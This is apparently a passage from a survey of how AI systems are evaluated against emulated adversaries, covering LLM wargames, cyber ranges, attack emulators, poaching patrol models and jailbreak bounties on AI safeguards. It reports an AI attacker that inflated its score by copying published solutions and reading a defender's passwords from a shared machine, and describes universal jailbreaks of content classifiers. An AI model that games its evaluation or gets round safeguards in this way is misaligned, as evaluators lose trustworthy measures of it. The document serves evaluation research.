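*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if others can check it. Matlin is especially worried about open-ended games, where a model may both decide what a player attempts and describe the result.

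The paper identifies five ways in which such games can fail:

- **Decision laundering:** roughly, a decision gains authority it hasn't earned because it came out of a simulation.
- **Adjudication opacity:** people can't see why the adjudicator ruled as it did.
- **Role collapse:** a model stops playing its assigned character. The pacifists and sociopaths who made the same choices in the study by Lamparth and colleagues are a possible example.
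- **Escalation through adjudication:** the rulings themselves push a crisis upwards.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the players miss possibilities that a real adversary might use.

Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions. As with red-teaming, a game can expose a dangerous recommendation, but good behaviour in a game doesn't establish that an agent is safe. Passing the test is even weaker evidence of safety if the opponent was a cautious model that never made a threat.

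A safety case for using an AI model to play a foreign leader would need evidence that the model resembles that leader closely enough for the intended use. It is hard to see where this evidence could come from if the model is used to forecast the leader's behaviour in a nuclear crisis. A safety case would be much easier to make for a more limited use, such as suggesting moves for human planners to examine, because it could rely on the planners' ability to reject bad suggestions.

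One objection is that human wargames have influenced military planning for generations without meeting this standard. Millennium Challenge 2002 would have struggled to meet it, and so would a game in which American university staff play the Chinese leadership. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be compared with human players rather than with perfection.

That is a fair standard for choosing which kind of player to use in a particular game. It is a weaker reason to relax the demand for a safety case, because AI players' errors can spread further. Two human red teams are likely to misjudge an adversary in somewhat different ways, and a planner who sees them disagree can tell that something may be wrong. If many planning staffs use the same model, they may all get the same mistaken picture of the adversary and take their agreement as confirmation.

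## Cyber ranges with emulated attackers and defenders

In a cyber range, evaluators can largely determine whether a move worked by checking which machines the attacker controls, whereas in a wargame somebody has to judge. But the opponent is still emulated, and a weak one can mislead evaluators. A weak attacker makes the defender under test look good, while a weak or absent defender makes an AI attacker look more dangerous than it would be on a defended network.

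### Defenders that meet a new attacker

The second CAGE Challenge simulated a company network of office computers, important servers and one critical operational server. The defender could look for intruders, remove them, set up decoys or restore a machine to a clean state. It lost points for each machine the attacker held and for each restoration, so a perfect score was zero. Entrants knew the two active attackers in advance, but not which one they would face in a given game. BLine is the fixed-path script described earlier, and Meander explores the network, taking over each part before moving on to the next.

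The winning team trained one specialist against each scripted attacker and a controller to choose between them. It lost 54.57 points in total. Wolk and colleagues built a comparison defender that had perfect information about the network and knew which attacker it faced, and it lost 54.73. The winner therefore had little left to improve by the competition's own measure. But *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that when a slower version of Meander attacked, the winner's controller chose the specialist trained against BLine and did very badly.

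Wolk and colleagues tested their own defenders against RandomMeander, a new version of Meander that may attack the same machine more than once. These are average losses over 1,000 games of 100 turns:

| Defender | Loss to Meander | Loss to RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 972.4 | 794.0 |
| Simple rule that restores machines | 192.6 | 175.2 |
| Hierarchical policy | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| Single tuned policy | 22.8 | 37.5 |
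| Combination of several ensembles | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Transfer learning | 18.2 | 24.7 |

On an undefended network, RandomMeander wasted turns on machines it already held and did 18% less damage than Meander. Against five of the six trained defenders, it did 11% to 65% more. It tried to retake machines that the defenders had cleaned. Meander's rules mostly forbid this, so the defenders had hardly seen it. An evaluator who ranked attackers by damage to an undefended network would have rejected RandomMeander as the easier test.

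The increases were small in absolute terms, about seven points for the best defenders, all of which still did far better than the simple rule. The test therefore casts more doubt on predictions of how much a defender will lose than on the choice of a trained defender over a simple one.

Training against only one scripted attacker may not be the best preparation even for that attacker. In the graph-based study, a defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse against it than one trained against both attackers.

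### How small changes to a script add up

The fourth CAGE Challenge has a larger network, a team of defenders and a less rigid attacker. The attacker picks a machine at random and then picks an action, with probabilities that depend on how much control it already has over that machine. When Rice and colleagues changed these settings, the losses of two leading defenders rose about sixfold. They also tested intermediate versions of the attacker on one of the defenders, KEEP, which shows where the increase came from:

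| Attacker | KEEP's average loss |
|---|---|
| Standard script | 187 |
| Gains control faster and does more damage, but still picks machines at random | 317 |
| The same, with 4% of its choice weighted towards machines it fully controls | 325 |
| 16% | 539 |
| 32% | 773 |
| 48% | 928 |
| 64% | 1,116 |

Faster progress and more frequent damage added about 130 points, and the attacker's habit of returning to machines it controlled added another 800. A forecast of real losses would therefore depend heavily on how often real intruders return to machines they control, which can't be measured in the simulator.

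The score also includes penalties that have little to do with the attacker. A team loses a point each time it restores a machine, a penalty not listed in the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and for about 40 of the 51 points that separate KEEP from the other leading defender, H-MARL. The rest of that gap reflects the work and services that users lose.

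Scores also depend on chance, because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random and the official test does not fix the random seed. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of an identical defender could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 scenarios. First and second place on the leaderboard are less than five points apart, which is too small a gap to support a ranking, even against the benchmark's only attacker.

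### From a simulator to a working network

Developers train defenders in simulators because real networks are too slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a study in which one training episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million episodes run one after another would take roughly 40 to 60 years. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in commercial use that learned to respond to attacks through reinforcement learning, so evidence for the approach comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

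Even a small mismatch between the simulator and the network can harm a defender's performance more than a new attacker does. Wolk and colleagues swapped the names of two servers that ran different operating systems, leaving the attackers and their routes unchanged. The total loss of their best competition entry rose from 57 points to 172, and two of their weaker entries now did better than it. The defenders had learned what to do for each named machine, including which decoys to place on it, and those decoys no longer suited the machine's operating system.

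Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, propose a way to measure this kind of failure. Their design keeps the attack fixed while varying the environment, and records whether a defender fails to recognise the attack, blames the wrong program, reads too much data or breaks a policy. For their experiment, they wrote one list of 11 events, five of them malicious, and converted it into three common log formats, so they did not measure transfer from a simulator to a working network.

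Two simple rule-based defenders flagged all five malicious events in every format. In the third format, which splits related facts across separate records, one defender identified the responsible program or machine for only three of the five events, while the other linked the records and did so for all five. In a single run, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly on the first two formats but detected only one of the five events in the third.

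This is good evidence that success with one log format does not guarantee success with another, since the events were identical. No attack took place during the test, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who reacts. Barbieri and colleagues also specified a trial on a mobile phone network but did not run it.

### Turning threat reports into attacks

A more realistic emulator might copy what known attackers have done. Most attempts start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods that the non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. Analysts, or more recently language models, match the behaviour in a threat report to entries in the catalogue. A tool then has to turn each entry into an action that works on a particular network, put the actions in order and run them. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*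 (2026) also treats recovery from failed steps as essential, because otherwise a person has to intervene.

The catalogue omits much of the original attack. Barbieri and colleagues cite measurements showing that its entries lack the detail needed for automatic replay, and that most software named in public threat data has no version number. The emulator's builder has to fill these gaps, so two builders could start from the same report, both accurately claim to follow the catalogue, and still produce attacks that differ in difficulty and in the traces they leave.

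*Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, 2026) shows that an attack plan can agree with the catalogue of attack techniques and still be technically unrealistic. A language model translated a 29-step plan based on a ransomware group from Windows to Linux. The translation scored a perfect 1.000 for preserving the structure of techniques and goals and 0.897 for preserving the kinds of trace a defender could observe, but only 0.43 for technical realism, where 0.990 was required. Some steps had become different actions. For example, a step for gaining access from outside became one for sending data out.

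Repeated automated runs of emulation tools also generally produce identical sequences of actions, which defenders can learn to recognise (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026, *Bounty Hunter*). Caldera, a widely used tool that MITRE originally developed, has a library of more than 1,700 actions. Each action lists the information it needs and produces, so the tool can determine which actions make others possible. Caldera's emulated attacker starts inside the network, so the tool does not test how well a defender keeps intruders out.

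Their own planner, Bounty Hunter, extends Caldera to cover the initial break-in and to vary its route. It values an action by its own reward plus a discounted share of the best action it makes possible:

*F*(*a*) = *r*ₐ + *g* × max *F*(next action)

If the goal is worth 1,000 and every other action is worth 1, the default discount of *g* = 0.4 gives the step just before the goal a value of 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and the step before that a value of about 161. The planner can take the available action with the highest value or choose one at random, with probability proportional to its value.

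Users can also multiply each value by a measure of how easily defenders notice the action, or divide by it to emulate a stealthy attacker. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues compared two ways of getting the same information, with detectability scores of 2 and 1.27. Dividing their shared value of 401 by these scores gives 200.5 and 315.7. If the planner chose at random between only these two options, weighted by value, it would take the quieter one 61% of the time.

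This variety is useful for training because defenders can't memorise one sequence. It doesn't make the emulator better at predicting real attackers, because the 61% comes from numbers the tool's users chose, not from how often any real group prefers the quieter method. The detectability scores come from logs and alerts in a test environment, so they don't change when a defender starts watching for something new. Bounty Hunter tries another route when an action fails, but it has no model of what the defender is doing.

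Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues tested the attack planner Bounty Hunter on two workstations and a server, with deliberately weak settings and Microsoft's antivirus software turned off. They based many of the actions on a documented campaign by a Russian state-linked group but replaced its phishing emails with password guessing. Bounty Hunter reached its goal, which shows that it works, but the test gives little evidence of how either the planner or the real group would fare against an active defender.

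### Four tools on the same network

The choice of tool can matter enormously. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (2026), Holm and Helgeson ran four tools on identical copies of a 56-machine network. They completed 283 tests of six hours each, giving the tools four different starting points inside the network. The last two columns are averages over all the tests:

| Tool | ATT&CK techniques it supports | Machines found, of 56 | Other machines taken over, of 55 |
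|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 49% | 56 | 53 |
| Caldera | 54% | 15 | 4 |
| Infection Monkey | 10% | 13 | 0 |
| Deep Exploit | 6% | 0 | 0 |

Caldera supports slightly more of the catalogue than Lore, but it took over far fewer machines and succeeded only when it started with administrator rights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Caldera, because most of its coverage comes from an add-on library and the tests used only its 162 standard actions. It still shows that a tool's coverage of the catalogue poorly predicts what it can do on a real network.

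The number of serious security alerts would have been an even worse guide. Deep Exploit took over nothing, yet it set off an average of 9,718 alerts per test, almost as many as Lore's 9,983. Reporting both tools equally well would have shown that a monitoring system detects noisy activity, but not that it can help stop an effective intruder.

Lore's results probably overstate its ability. Holm and Helgeson's agency developed it, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones Lore had encountered before. Lore also faced no opposition when it achieved its 97% success rate, because the machines had no active defences such as antivirus software and the monitoring system only recorded what happened.

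### AI attackers with and without defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added defenders to see how much difference they make. Their attacker ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and had to collect hidden markers called flags from the machines it broke into. They first ran it without opposition on eight networks, where it captured 67 of 164 flags in sessions of an hour each. They then chose two of the networks and tried AI defenders in different positions:

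| Defence | Flags captured on 6 machines | Flags captured on 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the larger network, the successful defenders blocked incoming traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. That keeps an intruder out, but a real company could not work that way. The CAGE Challenges at least penalize a defender for disruption, while this test counted only the flags.

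The study's measure of defensive success is also too generous. It credits the defender with every flag the attacker did not capture, including the ten on the larger network that the attacker also missed when nobody was defending. One badly placed defender therefore scored 33% even though the attacker captured the same number of flags as it had without a defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two commercial ranges designed for professional and military exercises. One represents a single company, and the other represents a healthcare provider and a government agency on separate networks. The defenders ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the research team's company, Alias Robotics:

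| Range | Defender | Session length | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, shortest session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None, longest session | 22 h 18 min | All 15 |
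| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The study presents the company result as a fall from 11 compromised machines to 6, but one of the two undefended sessions also ended with 6, partly because some workstations crashed. It also reports that the time to compromise tripled, from 4 h 11 min to 12 h 09 min. These figures are the lengths of whole sessions, so they don't measure how long the defender delayed any particular step. In the defended session, the attacker gained control of the company's central account system after about four and a half hours. For the two organisations, the study compares a defended session of under seven hours, in which the attacker took over no machines, with about 48 hours of undefended sessions, by the end of which the attacker had succeeded completely. A fairer comparison is with the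 shortest undefended session, in which the attacker took over three machines.

The alias2-mini defender probably contributed little to its perfect result there. It put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the firewalls it was meant to protect, and it monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result to the range's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. On the company range, the same model locked itself out after four hours. A test that only recorded whether a defender was present would have counted both cases as defended.

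Several conditions favoured the defenders. On the commercial ranges, they started 30 minutes early with administrator access and a full description of the network. The emulated attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the study probably overestimates how easily AI defenders would notice a careful human intruder.

The attacker also took advantage of the test itself. In one training lab it appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and the team could verify only 14. In another session it read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, from a computer the two agents shared. The team then moved the agents to separate machines. Real networks have no published solutions, so evaluators need to check how an attacker succeeded before treating its score as a measure of skill.

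Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay challenging as models improve, because both sides benefit from the same advances. That would keep the tests from becoming too easy but make scores harder to compare over time. If attackers and defenders improved equally, the attackers' success rate might stay at 30% for years while the danger to ordinary, slowly changing networks grew. Also running each new attacker against an unchanged defender would reveal that growth.

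### Attackers assigned to a known group

Balassone and colleagues used the same two commercial ranges for their experiment emulating five state-linked hacking groups. They ran 20 sessions, one for each combination of group, range and defender model. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques that the attackers used appeared in the assigned group's profile.

That figure measures only how many of the attacker's actions fit the profile, not how much of the profile the attacker used. The attackers used between 4% and 34% of each group's documented techniques, counting only those the ranges could support. The match also needs a baseline, because many groups share basic techniques, so an attacker with no assigned group might match some profiles almost as well.

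All 20 attackers began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only later, and only on the company network, where the attackers got far enough to show them. If a defence stops an attacker early, the evaluator therefore gets almost no evidence about whether the emulator resembled the group it was emulating.

None of the emulated attackers got in through phishing, built its own malware, encrypted its communications or erased its traces, although several of the profiles describe careful concealment. Some of this missing behaviour makes the real groups hard to catch, so detecting the emulators quickly does not show that a defender would detect the groups they represent. The model that carried out the attacks also drafted the list of techniques it had used, which a person then checked against the logs.

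### Comparison with human testers

Testing on a live network removes doubts about whether the machines are realistic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system named ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. This is better evidence of practical skill than a score on a simulated network, but the comparison group is small. If the ten people were a random sample of testers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of testers ARTEMIS would outperform runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

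The comparison is also better evidence of how well a system finds weaknesses than of how well it avoids defenders. Security staff who know about an authorised test may not block it as they would block a criminal. A system could outperform most human testers under those conditions and still do worse than a patient intruder who has to stay hidden for months.

### Conclusions that survive a change of emulator

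Large differences between defenders seem to survive best. *Trident* (2026) tested four defenders from the fourth CAGE Challenge against the standard script, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and an attacker designed with a language model. The table shows average losses, with those for the standard script worked out from the reported percentage changes:

| Defender | Standard script | Trained attacker | Attacker designed with a language model |
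|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, first version | 133 | 272 | 850 |
| Multi-agent | 171 | 262 | 1,717 |
| Graph-based | 202 | 311 | 2,084 |
| Hierarchical, second version | 941 | 315 | 2,242 |

The second hierarchical defender ranked last against all three attackers, though only narrowly against the trained one. The first hierarchical defender ranked first against two attackers and was within 10 points of first place against the third, a gap small enough to be chance. An evaluator choosing between these two defenders would have made the same choice with any of the three attackers.

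The size of the losses depends almost entirely on the attacker. The trained attacker did two thirds less damage to the second hierarchical defender than the simple script did, so training an attacker does not guarantee a harder test. An organisation that estimated its losses from any one column could be wrong by a factor of six or more.

Conclusions about whether an extra protection is worthwhile can also depend on the attacker used in the test. Rice and colleagues added a helper to KEEP that could see which machines the attacker held and order their restoration. It saved about 12 points per game against the standard attacker, barely distinguishable from zero, but roughly 625 against the most destructive version. No real product would have perfect information, but a company that tested a defence against a mild attacker could reject it even though it would be very valuable against a more destructive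 one.

Among the AI attackers, the most stable result is the difference between the two ranges. In the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in all ten sessions on the company range and in none on the range with two organisations, whichever group it played and whichever model defended. In one session on the second range, it took over two machines, but only after the defender had stopped. The researchers attribute the difference to how the second range separates its networks.

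That explanation is plausible but not proven, because the ranges also differed in their passwords and other protections. The result also comes from a single attacker model and applies only to sessions of about six hours. The same model had taken over all of the second range when it had several days and no opponent.

Findings about specific weaknesses depend less on which attacker exposes them. In every session where the defender left the original passwords on its security tools, the attacker used those tools against the network. A different attacker might have ignored the tools, so the experiment can't show how often real intruders would use them. But any intruder who reached the tools could have used the same passwords, so the passwords are worth changing however often that happens.

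## Field tests against real adversaries

The answers to most questions about a defence depend on what attackers do, although some flaws, such as default passwords on a security tool, are dangerous whoever the attacker is. Researchers can seldom check a model of an attacker against real attackers. Wildlife protection is an exception, because poachers strike often and leave evidence that rangers can find.

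### Modelling how attackers choose

Researchers plan park patrols and airport security by modeling them as a *security game*. A defender with too few guards to cover every target sets the probability of protecting each one, and an attacker who knows those probabilities picks one target. A perfectly rational attacker would always pick the target with the highest expected value, but people often don't.

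The *quantal response* model assumes that people choose better targets more often, but not always. If *U*ₜ is the expected value of target *t* to the attacker, the probability of an attack there is

*q*ₜ = e^(*λU*ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(*λU*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the targets. When *λ* is zero, attackers choose at random, and as it grows, they approach a best response. With *λ* = 0.76, an estimate from earlier experiments, an attacker choosing between two targets that differ by one point picks the better one 68% of the time.

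Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept this formula but replaced expected value with a *subjective utility*:

*Û*ₜ = *w*₁*x*ₜ + *w*₂*R*ₜ + *w*₃*P*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the probability that a guard protects the target, *R*ₜ is the reward for a successful attack, and *P*ₜ is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. A rational attacker would multiply the reward and penalty by their probabilities, whereas this model adds the three quantities with different weights. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from data on 33 people playing ten online games. With these weights, raising the chance of meeting a guard by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack there, relative to any other target, by about 63%. The reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to offset this.

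On 100 other versions of the game, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in only 51% of cases, though that was up from 8% for the original model.

Guard plans that used the new model also did better than plans from MATCH, a method that limits the damage from unexpected choices without predicting them. The difference was significant in 14 of 22 games, and the new model's plans did better in 13 of those. Against the most heavily improved version of MATCH, though, they did better in only five games and worse in three.

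Most of the players were online workers, but Nguyen and colleagues also recruited current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the workers, yet plans built on the model still beat plans that assumed perfect rationality. This is evidence that the result does not depend on one group of players, but the experts were playing an online game as stand-ins for real adversaries.

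### Sending rangers to predicted hotspots

Real poaching records were harder to predict. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) used 13 years of ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to test CAPTURE, a model that predicts attacks much as the subjective-utility model does. They scored each model by squaring the share of recorded attacks it predicted and dividing by the share of locations it flagged, so flagging the whole park would score 1. On the 2015 data, CAPTURE scored 1.08, while INTERCEPT, their combination of simple decision trees, scored 3.46. INTERCEPT flagged 41% of the locations with recorded attacks, and the formula implies that it flagged about 5% of all locations.

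A developer who had relied on the laboratory results would probably have picked the wrong kind of model for the park. This doesn't establish that poachers choose differently from laboratory players, because Kar and colleagues think the records were too sparse and noisy to support a complex model.

In a one-month field test of INTERCEPT, rangers patrolled two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom gone before. They found a poached elephant, an active snare, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. In total they made 25 findings, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around the same areas.

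Much of that elevenfold increase came from 19 signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, all from a single week. Excluding trespassing, there were 6 findings against an average of 2.08, or about three times as many. Extra patrols in neglected areas might also have produced more findings whatever the model predicted, and Kar and colleagues had no low-risk areas for comparison. Xu, Gholami and colleagues point out in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) that the result is inconclusive without a control group.

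According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the next test in the park lasted eight months and sent rangers to 27 areas with either high or low predicted risk. They recorded 17 signs of poaching in the five high-risk areas and five in the 22 low-risk areas.

### Poaching that nobody records

Rangers record poaching only where they look, and they often miss well-hidden snares. The chance that an attack enters the records is

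P(recorded) = P(attack) × P(detected, given an attack)

Suppose poachers have a 40% chance of attacking each of two areas. Rangers detect 75% of attacks in the area they patrol heavily and 25% in the other, so they record attack rates of 30% and 10%. A model that treats recorded attacks as all attacks will rate the first area as three times as dangerous. If rangers then patrol it even more, they will find more snares there, which will seem to confirm the prediction.

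A recorded snare is reliable evidence of poaching, but an empty record might mean only that nobody looked hard enough. Xu and colleagues therefore trained parts of their model on data that left out empty records from lightly patrolled places. For their field tests, they chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and did not tell the rangers which ones the model considered risky. They ran two tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and two in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The table shows how many of the one-kilometre squares that rangers patrolled had signs of poaching:

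| Test | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

The ranking was correct in all four tests, but at Murchison Falls the rangers walked further in the high-risk squares, even though they didn't know the predictions. In the first test, they covered about 4 km per high-risk square and 1.3 km per low-risk one. For every 100 km walked in each type of square, they found poaching in about 8 high-risk squares and 16 low-risk ones, which reverses the ranking.

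Counting by distance isn't quite fair either, because each square counts only once however far rangers patrol in it, and the low-risk figure comes from two detections. The first Murchison Falls test is best treated as weak evidence either way. The first Srepok test is much stronger evidence, because rangers patrolled 104 km in high-risk squares and 84 km in low-risk ones, and found poaching in 14 high-risk squares and no low-risk ones.

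Xu and colleagues report that the Srepok differences were statistically significant. Their test treats every square as independent, but the squares came from only 15 blocks of nine, and neighbouring squares probably share the same poachers. The test therefore underestimates the uncertainty.

During the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This comparison with the past has the same weakness as the one in the first Ugandan test. Xu and colleagues note that the number of rangers at Srepok had more than doubled in two years, and that an outbreak of illegal logging nearby drew some of them away during the tests.

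They also report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions improved snare detection by an average of 30%. They calculated that figure by scoring planned patrols with the model's own predictions, not from field results, so it is only as reliable as the model.

When rangers patrol an area more, poaching there falls in the next period, but some of it moves to neighbouring areas. A model that predicts poaching accurately can therefore become less accurate once rangers act on its advice. The field tests are good evidence that the model could find neglected hotspots over a few months. They don't measure whether the patrols reduced poaching across a whole park, or how the patrols would fare against poachers who had learned how the model worked.

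### Bounties on an AI safeguard

AI companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards because physical patrols can't find chatbot misuse the way rangers find poaching. Participants in these bounties choose their own methods, as real attackers do, but they follow the organiser's rules and are trying to win a prize rather than obtain a weapon.

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of *constitutional classifiers*, filters that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company first invited people to attack a prototype. As Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* explains, they had to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic later ran an automated test and a week-long public demonstration on a revised version. These results come from *Constitutional Classifiers*:

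| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty on the prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Public demonstration | 339 people, over 300,000 interactions | Four people passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the automated test, each prompt could succeed separately, while the bounty required answers to all ten questions, so a low score on one wouldn't guarantee a low score on the other. The results also depend on the grader. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) required an answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list.

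The two human tests are consistent with each other, though their results look different. In the first, none of 183 people succeeded. By the rule of 3/*n*, that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% among similar people making a similar effort. In the demonstration, 4 of 339 people succeeded, or 1.2%, a rate the first test was too small to rule out. Nobody got through in the first five days of the demonstration, so a four-day test would have found no breaks.

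A safeguard can resist attacks by blocking almost everything. The Decoder reports that the revised classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power but wrongly refused only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Their resistance is therefore more meaningful than that of the cyber-range defenders who cut off every server.

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bounty program to the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4, and made the program invitation-only. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks, found on public forums, that gave access to information about biological threats. Such reports are closer to field evidence because they can reveal methods that people developed for their own purposes, but they don't cover attackers who keep a working method secret.

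*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the classifiers and credits HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, with supporting the human red-teaming. The British and American government testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. Using several outside teams makes it less likely that one team's habits determine the result.

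FAR.AI has since compared safeguards by estimating what it would cost an attacker to break them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking either of the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300. Cost is more useful than a success rate alone for predicting misuse, because it helps show which attackers could afford to try. But the estimates are for FAR.AI's testers, and a less skilled attacker might have to spend more.

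A bounty also tests a safeguard only while the safeguard is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in coverage that lasted 11 months. No amount of time spent attacking the filters would have revealed that the company had left them off elsewhere. The gap shows that a robust filter doesn't guarantee the safety of a company's whole operation, though it isn't evidence that anyone misused the model.

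### Product evaluations and a real theft

Companies that buy security products face a similar problem. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, runs ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff copy the documented methods of a known hacking group and record what each product detects. MITRE usually names the group in advance, so vendors can prepare. It publishes the detections but says the evaluations are not a competitive analysis, and it doesn't score or rank the products, so any detection rate a vendor advertises is the vendor's own calculation.

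MITRE's staff know every step they took, so they can list the ones a product missed. Investigators of a real intrusion know only about the steps that left traces. A detection rate from the field therefore leaves out an unknown number of attacks that nobody noticed.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 illustrates another difference. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's account:

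- **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets unknowingly installed malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and those of colleagues.
- **September:** The attackers put a second engineer through sham job interviews and got malware onto a work computer. The computer's security tools missed it.
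- **20 October:** Through that computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the machines of the first engineer and a third.
- **29 October:** They used the third engineer's computer and credentials stolen from the first to carry out the theft.

Binance detected and removed the intrusion in June, which a product evaluation would probably have counted as a success. But the attackers kept what they had learned and returned to the same engineer four months later. An evaluation that replays one sequence of steps and then resets the network can't measure how useful that information is to an attacker.

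Testing the AI tool alone would have covered only the step on 20 October, not the interviews, the malware, the stolen credentials or the permissions that allowed the final step. Even that step would have been covered only if the testers had started with control of an engineer's computer. Testers working from outside the company might have found nothing wrong. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. Segal's company sells a product that monitors video calls for suspicious activity, so he has a commercial interest in how people understand such attacks, but his description matches Binance's account.

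Better testing of the tool might have prevented the theft, since the attackers used the tool to reach the two machines they needed. But they had spent months adapting to setbacks and might have found another route. We can't tell from one theft which would have happened, or how often attackers use their victims' AI tools. The account also comes from the victim, who may not have found every step the attackers took.

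Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If those and the theft were the only attacks, it stopped 98% of them, but the true rate could be lower because some attacks may have gone undetected. Even an accurate 98% would be a poor guide to Binance's losses, since the one known failure cost billions.

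## How to check an emulator and correct for its errors

Records of real attacks are usually too few and too incomplete to replace an emulator, but even a small set can help evaluators decide how much to trust the emulator. Researchers have compared emulators with real opponents in several ways, and an emulator that does well on one comparison can do badly on another.

### Matching actions and matching outcomes

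The most direct check is to compare the emulator's actions with those of real opponents in the same situations, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did with Maia's chess moves. A few games can supply hundreds of comparisons. But as with the students' wargames, the percentage of matches means little without a baseline. It can also hide crucial errors, since an emulator could match 95% of an opponent's moves and still never play the winning one.

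Evaluators can instead check whether the tested system gets the same results against the emulator as against real opponents. This is closer to what they want to know, but the results can agree by coincidence. In this invented example, criminals try to get a bank's AI agent to hand over accounts, either by impersonating customers or by using stolen passwords. Each method works 10% of the time. The bank then adds a check that stops all impersonation:

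| | Attempts using impersonation | Attempts using stolen passwords | Success before the new check | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real criminals | 80% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Emulator | 20% | 80% | 10% | 8% |

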